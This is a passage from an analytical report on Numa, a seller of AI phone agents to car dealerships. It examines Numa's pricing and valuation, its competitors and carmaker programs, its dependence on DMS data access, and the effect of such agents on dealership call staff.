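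The only price specific to Numa comes from a competitor. Shankaran, the founder of the voice AI company CallSphere, writes that Numa quotes dealerships $200 to more than $400 a month per store, and cites two websites that list AI products. This is weak evidence, and the price seems too low for a company with 160 employees. At $300 a month, 1,500 stores would bring in $5.4 million a year, or about $34,000 per employee.

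Other prices give a rough idea of what a dealer might accept:

| What the dealer buys | Monthly cost per store | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A website chatbot from a competitor | C$599 | DealerAI |
| One BDC employee | about $3,750–5,400 | Wanless |
| An outside call team at a Subaru dealership | about $4,000 | Numa |
| All of a store's software | $8,000–20,000 | QoreAI's *Per-Rooftop Pricing for Dealership Software* |

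QoreAI and DealerAI sell software to dealers, and Numa has a reason to make employees look expensive. Still, a price of $1,000 to $3,000 a month would fall between the cost of a simple chatbot and the cost of an employee.

Suppose a store pays $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. An extra $450 repair at a 50% margin brings in $225 of gross profit, so the store needs

$24,000 ÷ $225 ≈ 107 extra repair orders a year.

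That is about nine a month, less than 1% of what an average store writes. If the agent recovered half of the $179,000 in the earlier table, the store would gain about $90,000 for the $24,000 it pays. Numa's product can therefore pay for itself even if the company exaggerates the problem several times over.

If the workshop is already full, the software earns a return only by saving on labor. The Subaru dealership was paying about $48,000 a year for a call team it was unhappy with, so replacing that team with a $24,000 subscription would save money even without extra repairs. Wanless reports that a Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram dealership saved $90,000 to $110,000 a year by not having to hire two more people. Adding that saving to the profit from rescued calls would overstate the return, because those two employees would have rescued many of the same calls.

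In 2025, Numa offered to charge dealers only for appointments that its AI booked. Dealers would not pay for failed calls, but they would still pay for customers who would have booked anyway. With a 20% no-show rate, a booking that the store would otherwise have lost is worth an average of $180 in gross profit. If only one in four of the AI's bookings would otherwise have been lost, the average booking is worth $45 to the store. The store would then come out ahead with a $20 fee but lose money with a $60 fee, even if the agent never made a mistake.

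The offer also covered only the Appointment Agent. Call Intelligence had a fixed monthly fee per user, and the main platform cost extra, so a dealer comparing quotes would have to add up all three prices.

### What the $500 million pays for

Numa's reported valuation of $500 million is about $333,000 for each of its 1,500 current dealership customers. Whether that is expensive depends mostly on what a dealership pays, so the table shows three possible prices. The last column assumes that Numa keeps 75% of the price after paying for phone lines, AI models and customer support.

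| Monthly price per store | ARR | Valuation ÷ ARR | Gross profit from one store over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $18 million | 28 | $90,000 |
| $2,000 | $36 million | 14 | $180,000 |
| $3,000 | $54 million | 9 | $270,000 |

Numa's 2024 finances help narrow this down. AIM Research also reported that the company was close to breaking even that year, with about 70 employees and just over 600 dealerships. If each employee cost $150,000 a year, dealers must have paid about $10.5 million a year, or roughly $1,450 per store each month. This estimate is rough, because salaries in Montreal and Kansas City may be lower and dealers who pay in advance improve cash flow. Numa has added several products since then, so the middle row seems the most likely.

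A valuation of fourteen times ARR is high for a slow-growing company but fairly ordinary for one whose ARR is tripling. If Numa's ARR rose from $36 million to $108 million over the next year, its $500 million valuation would be less than five times ARR. If growth stopped and a buyer offered six times ARR, Numa would be worth $216 million, and the new investors would have lost more than half their money on paper.

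Even if Numa never issued another share, it would have to be worth $1.5 billion for the investors to triple their money. At the same six times ARR, that would require $250 million in ARR, or about 10,400 stores paying $2,000 a month or 6,900 paying $3,000. NADA counts only 16,990 franchised dealerships in the United States.

### Has Numa tripled once or several times?

Numa has reported threefold growth three times this year. In April, it said revenue had increased 200%, or tripled, over a year of record growth. In August, it said its ARR had tripled over the last year, and in November, Popa reported that ARR had tripled "this year".

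The periods of these three triplings overlap, and the first announcement was about a different measure, so they can't be multiplied together to get 27-fold growth. A company that signs many customers in December can triple its ARR before it records most of the revenue from them.

All three claims could still be true if Numa has grown at a steady rate of three times a year since the spring of 2025. Over the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026, its business would then have grown by a factor of

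3^(19/12) ≈ 5.7.

The number of dealerships grew much more slowly. If Numa added them at a steady rate between January 2025 and April 2026, it had about 820 in April 2025, so the number rose by a factor of only 1.8 over the 19 months. The average dealership would have to pay about three times as much as before.

That is possible, because a store that once paid only for text messages may now pay for five or six products. Ficus and SocketTime presumably brought subscriptions too, which would raise ARR without any growth in Numa's original business. But the three announcements may largely describe the same surge in late 2025 and early 2026. In that case, growth may already have slowed, and an investor would want to see the monthly figures before paying 14 times ARR.

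An older, more precise figure comes from the 2024 Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing American companies, which reported that Numa's revenue grew by 2,248% over three years. Revenue rose to more than 23 times its starting level, but the figure is less useful because Numa was still a small company selling to restaurants and shops around the beginning of that period. By August 2026, Numa gave its rank on the list as 443rd, down from 168th in 2024. Growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, so the lower rank isn't alarming, but it fits a company whose fastest growth is behind it slightly better than one that triples every year.

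### "A massive niche"

In an interview with Grigera Naón, Mir Arif of Blue Cloud compared car dealerships to jumbo shrimp and called them "a massive niche". The phrase makes sense because there are few dealerships but each is a large business. The average one sells $76.6 million worth of cars, parts and repairs a year and pays its 65 employees a total of $5.6 million. A $24,000 subscription is less than half a percent of that payroll.

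The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs Numa's competitor Toma, makes a similar argument. In *Investing in Toma*, its partners Amble, Moore and Zhou (2025) point out that dealerships do much of their business by phone and that nearly half of BDC employees leave each year. Net profit margins are in the low single digits, so even a small saving matters to the owner. Investors are also funding other kinds of dealership software. VINCUE (2026) announced $93 million in growth capital the day after Numa's round.

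Dealers seem willing to buy AI software. In a CDK Global survey cited by AIM Research, 63% of dealerships already used AI for service-related tasks in 2023. Numa doesn't have to persuade those dealers that AI is useful, but many of them may already have a supplier. Dealers can probably still afford new software. Their earnings came under pressure in 2026 but were still well above pre-pandemic levels, according to Digital Dealer.

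The main difficulty for investors is the limited number of dealerships. Even if every franchised dealership in the United States paid Numa $2,000 a month, its ARR would be $408 million. The number of dealerships isn't growing either. Auto Dealer Today's mid-2025 count of 18,393 is higher than the one used here, but it was also essentially unchanged from the end of 2024. Canada, other countries, independent used-car dealers and repair shops would add some customers, but Numa has built its product around the systems and surveys of franchised dealerships.

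Numa therefore has to sell more to each store. If it captured all the software spending that QoreAI estimates, its American revenue would be $1.6 billion to $4.1 billion a year. Most of that money goes to systems that Numa says it won't replace, such as the DMS. Still, the estimate helps explain why Numa, which started with missed calls, bought SocketTime. Overby quotes Roumeliotis as saying that dealerships "do not need another disconnected app" but an operating system, which can cost more than an app.

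Large dealership groups are also slowly becoming more common. According to NADA, 9.5% of owners had more than five dealerships in 2025, up from 5.6% in 2016. Numa can sign up dozens of stores with one sale to a large group, but the group can also demand a discount, and if it leaves, Numa loses all of those stores.

Costs could become a problem for Numa if its agents answer more of the calls. Its AI handled an average of 16,500 calls per dealership a year in the 2024 data. If a call lasts three minutes and costs Numa 10 cents a minute for the phone line and the models, that would come to about $5,000 a year, or a fifth of a $24,000 subscription. But Numa now wants to answer every call. Its recent totals imply about 175 calls of all kinds per dealership a day, which would cost around $19,000 a year and leave little of the subscription for salaries.

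AI models tend to get cheaper, so Numa may never face a bill like that. It could also charge by use, as DealerAI does by selling phone coverage in blocks of minutes. A dealer would then pay more in a busy month, which is fair if the calls bring in repairs but annoying if most callers are asking whether their car is ready.

The valuation depends even more on how long customers stay. If 10% of dealerships cancel each year, the average one stays for ten years, and at $2,000 a month Numa earns about $180,000 of gross profit from it. If 20% cancel, the average stay is five years and the profit is $90,000. Both are far below the $333,000 that investors paid per current customer. To earn that much from one dealership at $2,000 a month, Numa, which was founded nine years ago, would have to keep it for more than 18 years. Most of the valuation therefore depends on dealerships that Numa hasn't signed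 yet and on products that its customers haven't bought.

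## Who competes with Numa, and who controls its access to dealerships?

Numa has to sign many more dealerships to justify its valuation, and it needs the cooperation of carmakers and DMS companies to do so. Carmakers recommend software to their dealers and sometimes pay part of the bill. DMS companies control the records that Numa's agents read and often the calendars they write to. Some DMS companies also compete with Numa by offering their own AI agents, as do several startups.

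### What a carmaker's approval is worth

Franchised dealers are independent businesses and generally choose their own phone software, but carmakers can influence the choice by listing approved suppliers, negotiating a discount or refunding part of the price. GM, FordDirect and Stellantis, which makes Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles, have approved Numa on considerably different terms.

GM's approval is the easiest to value because dealers can put GM money toward Numa's product. Under its iMR program, GM allocates marketing funds to its dealers, who can spend them with approved suppliers and get part of the cost back, an arrangement the trade calls co-op funding. In its undated announcement of the approval, Numa told GM dealers they could get up to 50% off by using their iMR funds for the service department. Numa's *OFFICIAL GM iMR TURNKEY AND PARTS VENDOR* says the funds now cover its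 sales agent too, and that dealers can sign up through GM's portal.

"Turnkey" seems to mean that the supplier handles the paperwork. The trucking magazine CCJ reported that when GM gave that status to Work Truck Solutions, an online listing service for commercial vehicles, dealers no longer had to submit invoices for reimbursement.

For a store paying an assumed $2,000 a month, a 50% refund would cut the extra repair orders that Numa has to bring in from 107 a year to about 54. But a dealer's iMR allocation is limited, and Numa is competing for it with everything else on GM's list. Hireology's *GM Dealers Can Now Use Parts/Service iMR Funds for Hiring Software* (2026) explains that the parts and service money traditionally went to advertising but can now also pay for hiring software. Traver Connect (2025) announced that all of its services for dealership call teams qualify too. The refund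 is worth less to a dealer who has to cancel useful advertising to get it than to one with funds left over.

FordDirect, a joint venture between Ford and its franchised dealers, selected Numa in August 2026. The deal does not appear to be exclusive, although Popa describes Numa as FordDirect's AI vendor. In the press release on WardsAuto, Numa is "a strategic AI vendor", and FordDirect's chief executive welcomes it to a "lineup". Podium, a competitor, had joined FordDirect's program in 2025 with special pricing for Ford and Lincoln dealers and a planned connection to FordDirect's customer data platform.

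The Stellantis approval looks the weakest. Numa (2025) announced its listing on MarketCenter, an internal portal where more than 2,600 American and 440 Canadian dealers can find approved suppliers, but mentioned no refund. Proactive Dealer Solutions (2024) had put its voice assistant, Brooke.ai, on the same portal 21 months earlier.

Some of Numa's rivals have better terms from Stellantis. According to Matador AI's *Matador Partners with Stellantis to Offer Dealers 100% Co-Op Eligibility* (2026), eligible dealers can get a full refund on selected products that follow up sales leads. Impel advertises the same refund for its sales agent, which works by text and email. A Stellantis dealer who wants help with sales leads could find either product cheaper than Numa's, even if its list price is higher. GM also approved Impel's chat agent for all participating American dealers in July (Impel, 2026).

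| Program | What Numa gets | Dealerships using Numa | Others in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | sign-up through GM's portal, refunds of up to 50% | over 240 | Impel, Traver Connect |
| FordDirect | FordDirect offers Numa to its dealers | over 170 | Podium |
| Stellantis | a listing on MarketCenter | over 175 | Impel, Matador, Proactive |

These counts, which come from Numa, add up to about 585 dealerships, well under half of its 1,500 customers. Many of the others sell brands outside these programs, including two customers Grigera Naón names, Longo Toyota and Norm Reeves Honda. Numa doesn't need approval to make a sale, and the 170 Ford and Lincoln stores were already using it when FordDirect selected it.

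Approval also doesn't produce many sales by itself. Popa calls the programs "open doors, not signed customers", and Numa is in just under 6% of the Ford and Lincoln dealer network and about the same share of Stellantis's.

The listing may have helped at Stellantis. Numa's *How Stellantis dealers run service now* says the company had 40 Stellantis stores two years ago, so the number has more than quadrupled while Numa's total customer count has a little more than doubled. But 40 is a small base, and MarketCenter didn't list Numa until about halfway through those two years. FordDirect will be a better test, because anyone can compare next year's number of Ford dealers with the 170 who signed up without its help.

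A store count also doesn't show how much each store uses the product. Numa reports 138,000 service appointments at its GM stores, or about 575 per store. Across all its customers, the total is four million appointments, or nearly 2,700 per store. The GM stores may have joined later or may use the booking agent less, and the larger total may include test drives. The 575 appointments per GM store are less than half the number of repair orders an average dealership writes in a month.

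Numa's Stellantis page reports 254,140 scored conversations in 90 days at Stellantis dealers, and its Ford page gives exactly the same number for Ford dealers. At least one of the pages is almost certainly wrong.

### Startups selling much the same thing

Of Numa's competitors, Podium has the most similar history. It started in Utah in 2014 by helping local businesses collect online reviews, moved into text messaging and now sells an "AI Employee" that many dealers know as Jerry. It is also much richer than Numa, having raised $201 million in 2021 at a $3 billion valuation. In the FordDirect announcement, Podium reported 1,800 dealers using its AI, more than Numa has today. Numa therefore can't safely call itself the largest, although Podium's count could include independent used-car lots, so Podium may not be ahead among franchised dealerships.

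Flai is the youngest of the group. According to *Flai*, a profile by Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed it, co-founder Ari Polakof had the idea after spending 30 minutes on hold to book a service appointment. The founders visited ten dealerships that weekend and signed their first customer a few days later. Flai's product answers calls at any hour and calls customers about recalls. Larronda (2026) reports in *Flai, startup de IA creada por uruguayos en San Francisco* that the company raised $27 million in October from investors including Base10, First Round and Toyota Ventures.

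Toyota's involvement could matter more than any of Numa's approvals. A carmaker that has invested in a supplier gains when its dealers choose it, while one that lists ten suppliers has little reason to care which they pick. Toma, another competitor, says in its vendor profile *Flai* that Flai already connects closely with Toyota and Lexus programs.

The same profile says more than 50 new customers start using Flai each month. Numa has added about 36 dealerships a month since October 2024. If each Flai customer is one dealership, Flai is growing faster in absolute numbers, little more than a year after its founding.

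Flai's other headline figure, retention of more than 97%, is hard to interpret without a period. If it means that 97% of customers stay from one month to the next, the share remaining after a year is

0.97^12 ≈ 69%.

That would be poor for business software. Keeping 97% for a full year would be excellent, but few of Flai's customers can have been there that long. Flai's market statistics are also imprecise. Its Y Combinator profile puts the share of sales leads that arrive after hours at 56% in one place and 60% in another, while FordDirect's figure is nearly 40%.

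STELLA Automotive AI handles incoming calls, books service appointments and follows up sales leads. It announced a $22.1 million Series B in August. Zulovich (2026), in *STELLA Automotive AI gains $22.1M in Series B financing*, reports that part of this sum was convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when a company raises its next round. STELLA already had that money, so the round brought in less than $22.1 million of new funding. Maroone USA, a dealership group, led the round. This is a good sign for the product, because dealers have experience running service departments and few venture capitalists do.

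Toma started with service calls in 2024. Toma said Andreessen Horowitz led its $17 million Series A, joined by Y Combinator, the dealership and vehicle services company Holman, and Yossi Levi. Levi founded CarDealershipGuy, whose news site covers Toma's competitors, including Numa.

By November 2025, Toma's agents had automated more than a million calls and were bringing dealerships an average of $30,000 a month in additional service revenue, according to Toma (2025). That is $360,000 a year, about the same as the $358,000 that missed calls might realistically cost the average store in Numa's data. An agent is unlikely to recover all of that, so Toma's average probably includes revenue from some customers who would have booked anyway.

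Toma now seems to be moving away from individual dealerships. On its site, Toma describes its products as "AI Coworkers for the Automotive Enterprise" and compares seven other vendors. Its profile of Flai offers "Toma dealers" two free months with Flai and links to a dedicated booking page. Toma probably doesn't plan to keep those customers, since it is helping a rival recruit them. If Toma is leaving, Numa has one fewer competitor, but Flai may get many of Toma's dealerships.

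| Company | Where it started | Latest round covered here | Claimed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numa | texting for small businesses | $45 million, November 2026 | over 1,500 dealerships |
| Podium | online reviews for local businesses | $201 million, 2021 | 1,800 dealers |
| Flai | unanswered dealership calls | $27 million, October 2026 | over 50 new customers a month |
| STELLA | dealership calls | $22.1 million, August 2026, including converted loans | no comparable count |
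| Toma | service calls | $17 million, June 2025 | over 1 million calls by November 2025 |

Numa has raised more in total than Flai, STELLA and Toma raised in these three rounds combined, which helps it hire engineers. But it is unclear what those engineers can build that the other companies can't. All of them can buy good voice models from the same few suppliers, and in 2025 Toma launched an inbox for calls, texts and follow-ups much like Numa's. Impel also uses Numa's slogan, selling its own "AI Operating System".

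Dealers can also switch quickly. Flai reports that new customers are running in under seven days, and Numa says most stores adding its sales agent go live "in days". Fast installation helps rivals take stores from Numa as well as helping Numa win them. One of Numa's Stellantis customers, Tacoma Dodge Chrysler Jeep, says removing Numa would be like "tearing the transmission out of a car". This is more likely to be true of a store where employees work in Numa's inbox all day than of one that uses it only to answer missed calls.

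### The DMS company as supplier and rival

All of these startups need information from a dealership's DMS. The main suppliers in the United States are CDK, Reynolds, Tekion and Cox Automotive. Cox owns both the DMS Dealertrack and the scheduler Xtime, so a dealership that uses both products, and any AI agent that works there, depends on one company for customer records and the appointment calendar.

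Tekion is the clearest example of how a partner can become a rival. In March, Numa joined Tekion's Automotive Partner Cloud, a program for outside software companies, and connected its Appointment Agent to Tekion's scheduler. In June, Tekion introduced Salesperson AI, an agent that answers buyers' questions about prices, availability and vehicle details. Tekion already had agents named Scheduler AI, Service AI and Technician AI (Zulovich, 2026, *Tekion deploys 4 new additions to agentic AI suite*). Tekion also launched T1 Pro, a single screen from which employees can direct the agents across departments. T1 Pro is close to what Numa means by an operating system, and Tekion already keeps the dealership's accounts.

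Reynolds and Reynolds partnered with STELLA on an AI tool that the two companies presented around the time of the dealers' trade show in early 2025, according to Digital Dealer's *Trending Auto Retail News*. CDK Global has the same kind of carmaker support as Numa. It advertises that GM has certified its connections to GM's systems and that dealers can use iMR funds for part of CDK's CRM. AI came up in almost every conversation that Canadian Auto Dealer's *Inside NADA* (2026) reported from the February 2026 show, where the interviewees included CDK, Reynolds, Tekion and Podium.

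A software company usually gets access to a DMS by joining the supplier's partner program. The supplier certifies the product by reviewing it and its security, then opens an application programming interface (API) through which the product can exchange data with the DMS. The contract specifies which records the partner can read and which it can change. Certification may cover only reading, because a faulty program with permission to change records could alter a repair order and affect a customer's bill.

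Partners commonly pay a monthly fee for each connected dealership. Numa hasn't disclosed what it pays, but a moderate fee of, say, $300 a month would take 15% of a $2,000 subscription. If Numa keeps 75% of the price before the fee, it would keep 60% after it. A DMS company with its own agent doesn't have to pay an outsider for the same data, so it could charge less than Numa and earn as much.

### Lawsuits over dealer data

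Software companies once had a cheaper way to get dealers' data. A dealer would give a data company a login to the DMS, and the data company's program would copy the records and pass them to the dealer's other suppliers. Dealers argued that the data were theirs to share. CDK and Reynolds argued that outside programs using employee passwords were a security risk and burdened their systems. Both arguments have merit. A dealer should be able to use its own customer list, but a shared password gives an outsider more access than it needs and makes it hard to trace who did what.

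Authenticom, a data company in Wisconsin, sued CDK and Reynolds in 2017. It accused them of agreeing two years earlier to stop competing over data access and to shut out independent companies. A federal judge ordered them to give Authenticom access while the case continued. An appeals court overturned the order within months because it forced the two companies to do business with Authenticom on terms the judge had set. Dealers and software companies filed similar suits, which the courts combined in Chicago. The software companies said the alleged agreement had made them pay far too much for connections.

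The largest claims ended in settlements. Reynolds agreed to pay dealers $29.5 million in 2018. In 2024, CDK agreed to pay dealers $100 million and software companies $630 million. CDK settled with the software companies shortly before trial, so no jury decided whether CDK and Reynolds had conspired against them.

The outcome is only partly reassuring for Numa. A DMS company that has paid hundreds of millions of dollars, or watched a competitor do so, will probably hesitate to make another deal to keep outsiders away from dealers' data. But the appeals court's decision shows how reluctant judges can be to dictate the terms of access. A DMS company acting alone has much more freedom to set fees, require certification and decide which functions to open, and it is free to build a better agent than its partners.

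State law gives dealers some further protection. A 2019 Arizona law stops DMS companies from blocking dealer-authorized data companies that meet security standards. CDK and Reynolds challenged the law, and in 2021 a federal appeals court declined to suspend it.

Disputes continued after the settlements. Tekion sued CDK in December 2024, alleging that CDK made it difficult for dealers to take their data with them when they switched to Tekion. Tekion was the newcomer seeking access in that dispute, but it is the company granting access to Numa, and it now sells its own agents.

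### The specialist's case and the incumbent's

Specialists such as Numa have the strongest case with dealership groups that have grown by buying other dealerships. Suppose a group has twelve stores, five on CDK, four on Reynolds and three on Tekion. Tekion's agents would suit only the last three. The group could buy a different agent for each system, but its managers would have three sets of reports and three definitions of a booked appointment. Numa connects to all three systems, so the group could use one product everywhere and compare its stores.

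The other argument for the specialist is that much of what a customer says never reaches the DMS. A repair order shows that the brakes needed new pads, but not that the owner called three times, left an angry voicemail and mentioned wanting a bigger car. Numa's inbox keeps that history, and the AI uses it to work out why a customer is calling again, according to Used Car News. A DMS company could build the same thing, and Tekion may be trying to, but dealerships would first have to agree to move their calls and texts to a new system.

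The incumbent's case is strongest in a dealer group that runs Tekion in all its stores. Tekion already has a contract with the group, and its agent can read the repair order and the calendar without another company's permission. If Tekion changes how its scheduler handles loan cars, it can update its own agent the same day, while Numa may have to wait for a new version of the connection. When a booking goes missing, the dealer can call one company instead of two that could each blame the other.

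Many dealers will accept the incumbent's agent if it is nearly as good as Numa's and adds only a small charge to a bill they already pay. They can easily switch phone agents, but few will replace their DMS to get a better phone agent.

Buying SocketTime gives Numa some protection, because it now has its own scheduler. At stores that use it, Numa's agents would need another company's permission for fewer tasks. They would still need the DMS for customer records and accounts. Numa would also have to persuade stores that are happy with Xtime or Tekion's scheduler that a better connection justifies replacing a working system, and Tekion can use the same argument against Numa.

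## What happens to the employees who answered the calls?

AI agents at dealerships do work that employees do now or that nobody has had time to do. An agent that answers only missed calls takes little work from employees, but one that answers every call could take over much of a receptionist's work.

A dealership that needs less staff time on the phone can hire fewer people as others leave, cut the hours of those who stay, give them different duties, or lay people off. A vendor can describe any of these as a saving, but they have very different consequences for employees.

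### Five jobs that depend on the phone

NADA's *2021 Dealership Workforce Study* (2021), which covers 1,905 dealerships, has the most detailed public figures on these jobs. The figures are for 2020, when the pandemic led many dealers to furlough staff, so the exact rates may be unusual. The last column is based on what Numa's products do.

| Job | Yearly turnover | Median time at the dealership | Median pay | Work the agents can do |
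|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | 82% | 1.5 years | $28,053 | answering and directing calls |
| BDC representative | 72% | 1.4 years | $36,200 | booking visits, calling customers back |
| Appointment coordinator | 67% | 1.7 years | $32,338 | booking visits |
| Service advisor | 45% | 2.7 years | $69,284 | repair updates, drafting replies |
| Warranty administrator | 24% | 6.2 years | $44,870 | preparing claims |

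NADA calculates turnover by dividing the year's departures by the number of employees at the end of the year. If three people leave the same job one after another, that counts as three departures, so a rate of 72% doesn't mean that 72% of the people employed in January had left by December.

Amble and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz gave no source for their much lower figure for BDC turnover, "nearing 50%", which they called more than twice the national average. The closest matches in NADA's study are 48% for BDC managers and 46% for all dealership employees. BDO's *The War For Talent* describes that 46% as about double the average for most industries, so Amble and colleagues may have applied a figure for all employees to BDCs. Their comparison with the national average is also doubtful, since NADA put turnover in the whole private sector at 57%.

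A later edition of the study has less detail on phone staff. NADA reported turnover of 42% for all dealership employees in 2024 and 43% for service advisors.

### How a team shrinks without layoffs

Team Gillman, a family-owned group in Houston with seven locations, is the clearest example of fewer hires. Some of its BDC employees left and the group didn't need to replace them, according to Numa's *Team Gillman uses AI agents to increase revenue, reduce headcount*. Marla Cardenas, who oversees the BDC and the reception staff, calls Numa "a big reason why". The title suggests that the group cut jobs, but the text reports only these departures.

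Numa doesn't give a number of jobs or a time period, and it doesn't mention layoffs. It also says the group has "grown" its BDC, which is hard to reconcile with a smaller headcount unless "grown" means that the BDC does more work. In its list of case studies, Numa mentions only reduced costs.

Cardenas gives figures for one task, getting back to callers who hang up. Numa texts them, and if they don't reply, it follows up with an AI-assisted call. Of 1,203 customers who needed a call back, the group reached 662 this way and made appointments with 190. If each call took three minutes, 1,203 calls would take one employee about 60 hours, or a week and a half of work.

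A BDC can shrink quickly if the dealership doesn't replace people who leave. In NADA's 2021 study, 58% of BDC representatives had been at their dealership for at least a year and 27% for at least three years. If those shares are typical of a team whose size is stable, a BDC of ten that stopped hiring would have about six people after one year and fewer than three after three years. Nobody would have lost a job to the software, but the dealership would have turned away people it would otherwise have hired, many of them probably looking for a first office job.

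About 90% of warranty administrators, by contrast, had been at their dealership for at least a year, so a dealer who wanted fewer of them would have to move them to other work, dismiss them or wait a long time for them to leave. Their jobs may be at little risk for now, because less detail has been published about Numa's warranty product than about its other products.

The software can also create work. The Team Gillman page quotes a sales consultant, Arisha Walker, whose dealership hired an extra BDC employee to answer the sales messages in Numa's inbox. Walker says this employee sells an average of 15 cars a month.

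### More effective or smaller?

Most dealer groups that adopt voice AI keep the same number of BDC employees and use the software to handle growth, according to Hodges, who cites no survey or count. Numa's guide warns against using AI as a substitute for staff and says a good installation makes a team "more effective, not smaller".

This doesn't necessarily contradict the Team Gillman case. The group was building two more locations when Numa published its account. If it runs nine stores with the staff it had for seven, its headcount is flat, and it has still hired fewer people than it would have without the software.

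The guide also says that teams using Numa become two to three times as effective at managing customer volume, which is harder to reconcile with a flat headcount. A six-person BDC that doubled its capacity would need twice as much work to stay busy. Ordinary growth won't supply that, since repair orders in NADA's data rose by only about 2% in 2025. Missed calls would add some work, but the agent is there to answer those. In practice, most of the rest would have to come from calling customers who haven't called the dealership.

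The dealership group Norm Reeves has a central business development center (BDC) where 24 employees serve more than ten stores and take 800 to 1,000 service calls a day. Numa's *Norm Reeves streamlines customer operations and accelerates growth* reports that inbound calls to the BDC fell by up to 30% and that its capacity for outbound calls rose by up to 30%.

If calls had fallen by 30% at every store, each employee would have had 10 to 13 fewer a day, which across the team equals the inbound work of about seven people. The group could have cut several jobs, but Numa says it had employees use the time to look for new business. The true reduction was probably smaller, since "up to 30%" describes the best stores.

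Some of the work also moved to other employees. Up to 30% of the BDC's calls were questions about repairs, and its mostly remote staff had to find a service advisor, get the answer and pass it on. Numa sent those calls directly to the advisor. This saved the BDC a lot of time and the customer some waiting, but the advisor still had to answer. Numa's newer software can tell customers the status of their repair without the advisor if the repair order is up to date.

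Employees who move from answering calls to making them may soon see the software take over that work too. Numa's Opportunities product already contacts customers on its own, and at Team Gillman the software helps return missed calls. Numa says it keeps people involved "where judgment, empathy, and trust matter most". If so, employees would be more likely to keep handling calls with angry customers than reminders about oil changes.

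Service advisors have more to gain because they usually earn commission, so time away from the phone can turn into higher earnings. Their average pay was $96,561 in 2024. Cardenas says advisors at Team Gillman could spend more time with each customer and sold more as a result. But a manager could instead give each advisor more customers. If three advisors can then do the work of four, those three may earn more while the dealership cuts the fourth job.

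There is no evidence of shorter hours. BDC representatives were scheduled for an average of 39.8 hours a week in 2024, up from 39.7 in 2023. Numa's booking agent was still new in early 2025, so these figures are too old to show its effect.

### When the lost job is at another company

A dealership can also use AI to replace an outside call team, which leaves its own payroll unchanged. *AI for Dealerships* (Lauture, 2024) describes such a switch at the ForAnyAuto Group, where Lauture managed Nissan service. The group had paid a contractor, WorldwideBDC, $8,600 a month. It switched to Numa in July 2024 and saved $6,880 a month.

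Numa was cheaper than the contractor but "rescued" fewer calls and voicemails, 73.4% compared with 88%. Lauture's Numa-branded slides justify the lower rate on cost, but also say the contractor handled calls badly and turned away people who wanted service for an Infiniti. The slides don't report what happened to the contractor's employees, who may have moved to another client or lost hours or jobs.

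The saving also implies that Numa charged $1,720 a month. If that covered both the Nissan and Mazda service departments, each paid $860, well below the $2,000 per store assumed in the calculations of Numa's value. Numa has since added products, so a store may pay more today.

Dealerships can drop call teams for reasons other than AI. Michael's Subaru of Bellevue ended its contract with an outside team after three months because the callers "didn't know my business", its service director told Numa. The dealership made that decision before it chose Numa.

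### What research on customer service shows

The best-known study of AI in customer service, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), examined AI that helps employees. It followed 5,172 human support agents as a large business software company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers, and the employees could edit or ignore them. The gradual rollout let the researchers compare employees who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet.

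Employees with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced employees, while the best ones became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Employees with two months' experience performed as well with the assistant as those with more than six months' experience did without it. Employees also kept some of the improvement when the software was down, which suggests they had learned from it. Fewer new employees quit with the assistant than without it.

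These results are encouraging for a BDC, where half the representatives have been at the dealership for less than a year and a half. Numa's drafted replies and call coaching are the products most similar to the assistant in the study. An agent that answers the phone itself differs from that assistant because new employees learn nothing from calls that never reach them. If the agent handles all the calls about oil changes, new employees may have to start with harder ones, such as billing disputes.

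Even help for employees can reduce the number a company needs. If each person does 15% more, the same work requires

100 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 87

employees instead of 100. The company could keep all 100 if it had 15% more work for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their study wasn't designed to measure effects on total employment or wages, and they raise the possibility that companies will later replace these employees with more powerful systems. The first version of their paper came out in April 2023, long before today's voice agents.

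The benefits also vary between workplaces. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI help improved conversations but did not resolve more of the customers' problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best employees. At a dealership, AI might similarly make updates to customers friendlier without speeding up repairs that are waiting for parts.

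In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center employment stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, which makes a general slowdown a less likely explanation.

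Employees who leave often end up worse off. In middle-income countries, half of those who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move to better-paid fields such as technical support or software.

Other reports show offshore work growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) says that outsourcing in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still expanding. That total includes information technology and other office services, so it could grow even while call centers shrink. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports rapid growth in overseas call centers themselves, which is harder to reconcile with Revelio's data. If American companies are still moving calls abroad, AI can't explain every job lost in the United States.

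The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to federal data in Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The magazine expects employers to need more than 750,000 replacements a year because so many people quit. Even if the whole decline happened in one year, employers could have achieved it by leaving about one in seven vacancies unfilled. Job postings fit this explanation. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* puts customer service postings about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs are above theirs.

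Some companies have replaced people more directly. The Swedish payments company Klarna replaced 700 of its roughly 3,000 customer service agents with AI in 2024, according to Carrier Management (2025). It saved money but found it still needed skilled people for some cases.

A dealership has less room for cuts like Klarna's. It may have only two or three people on the phones, so a 23% cut would be less than one person. Its service advisors also do much of their work in person, while call center employees mostly handle calls. And many of the calls that Numa's agents answer would otherwise have gone to voicemail. But a group with a central BDC looks much more like a call center, and large groups are becoming more common.

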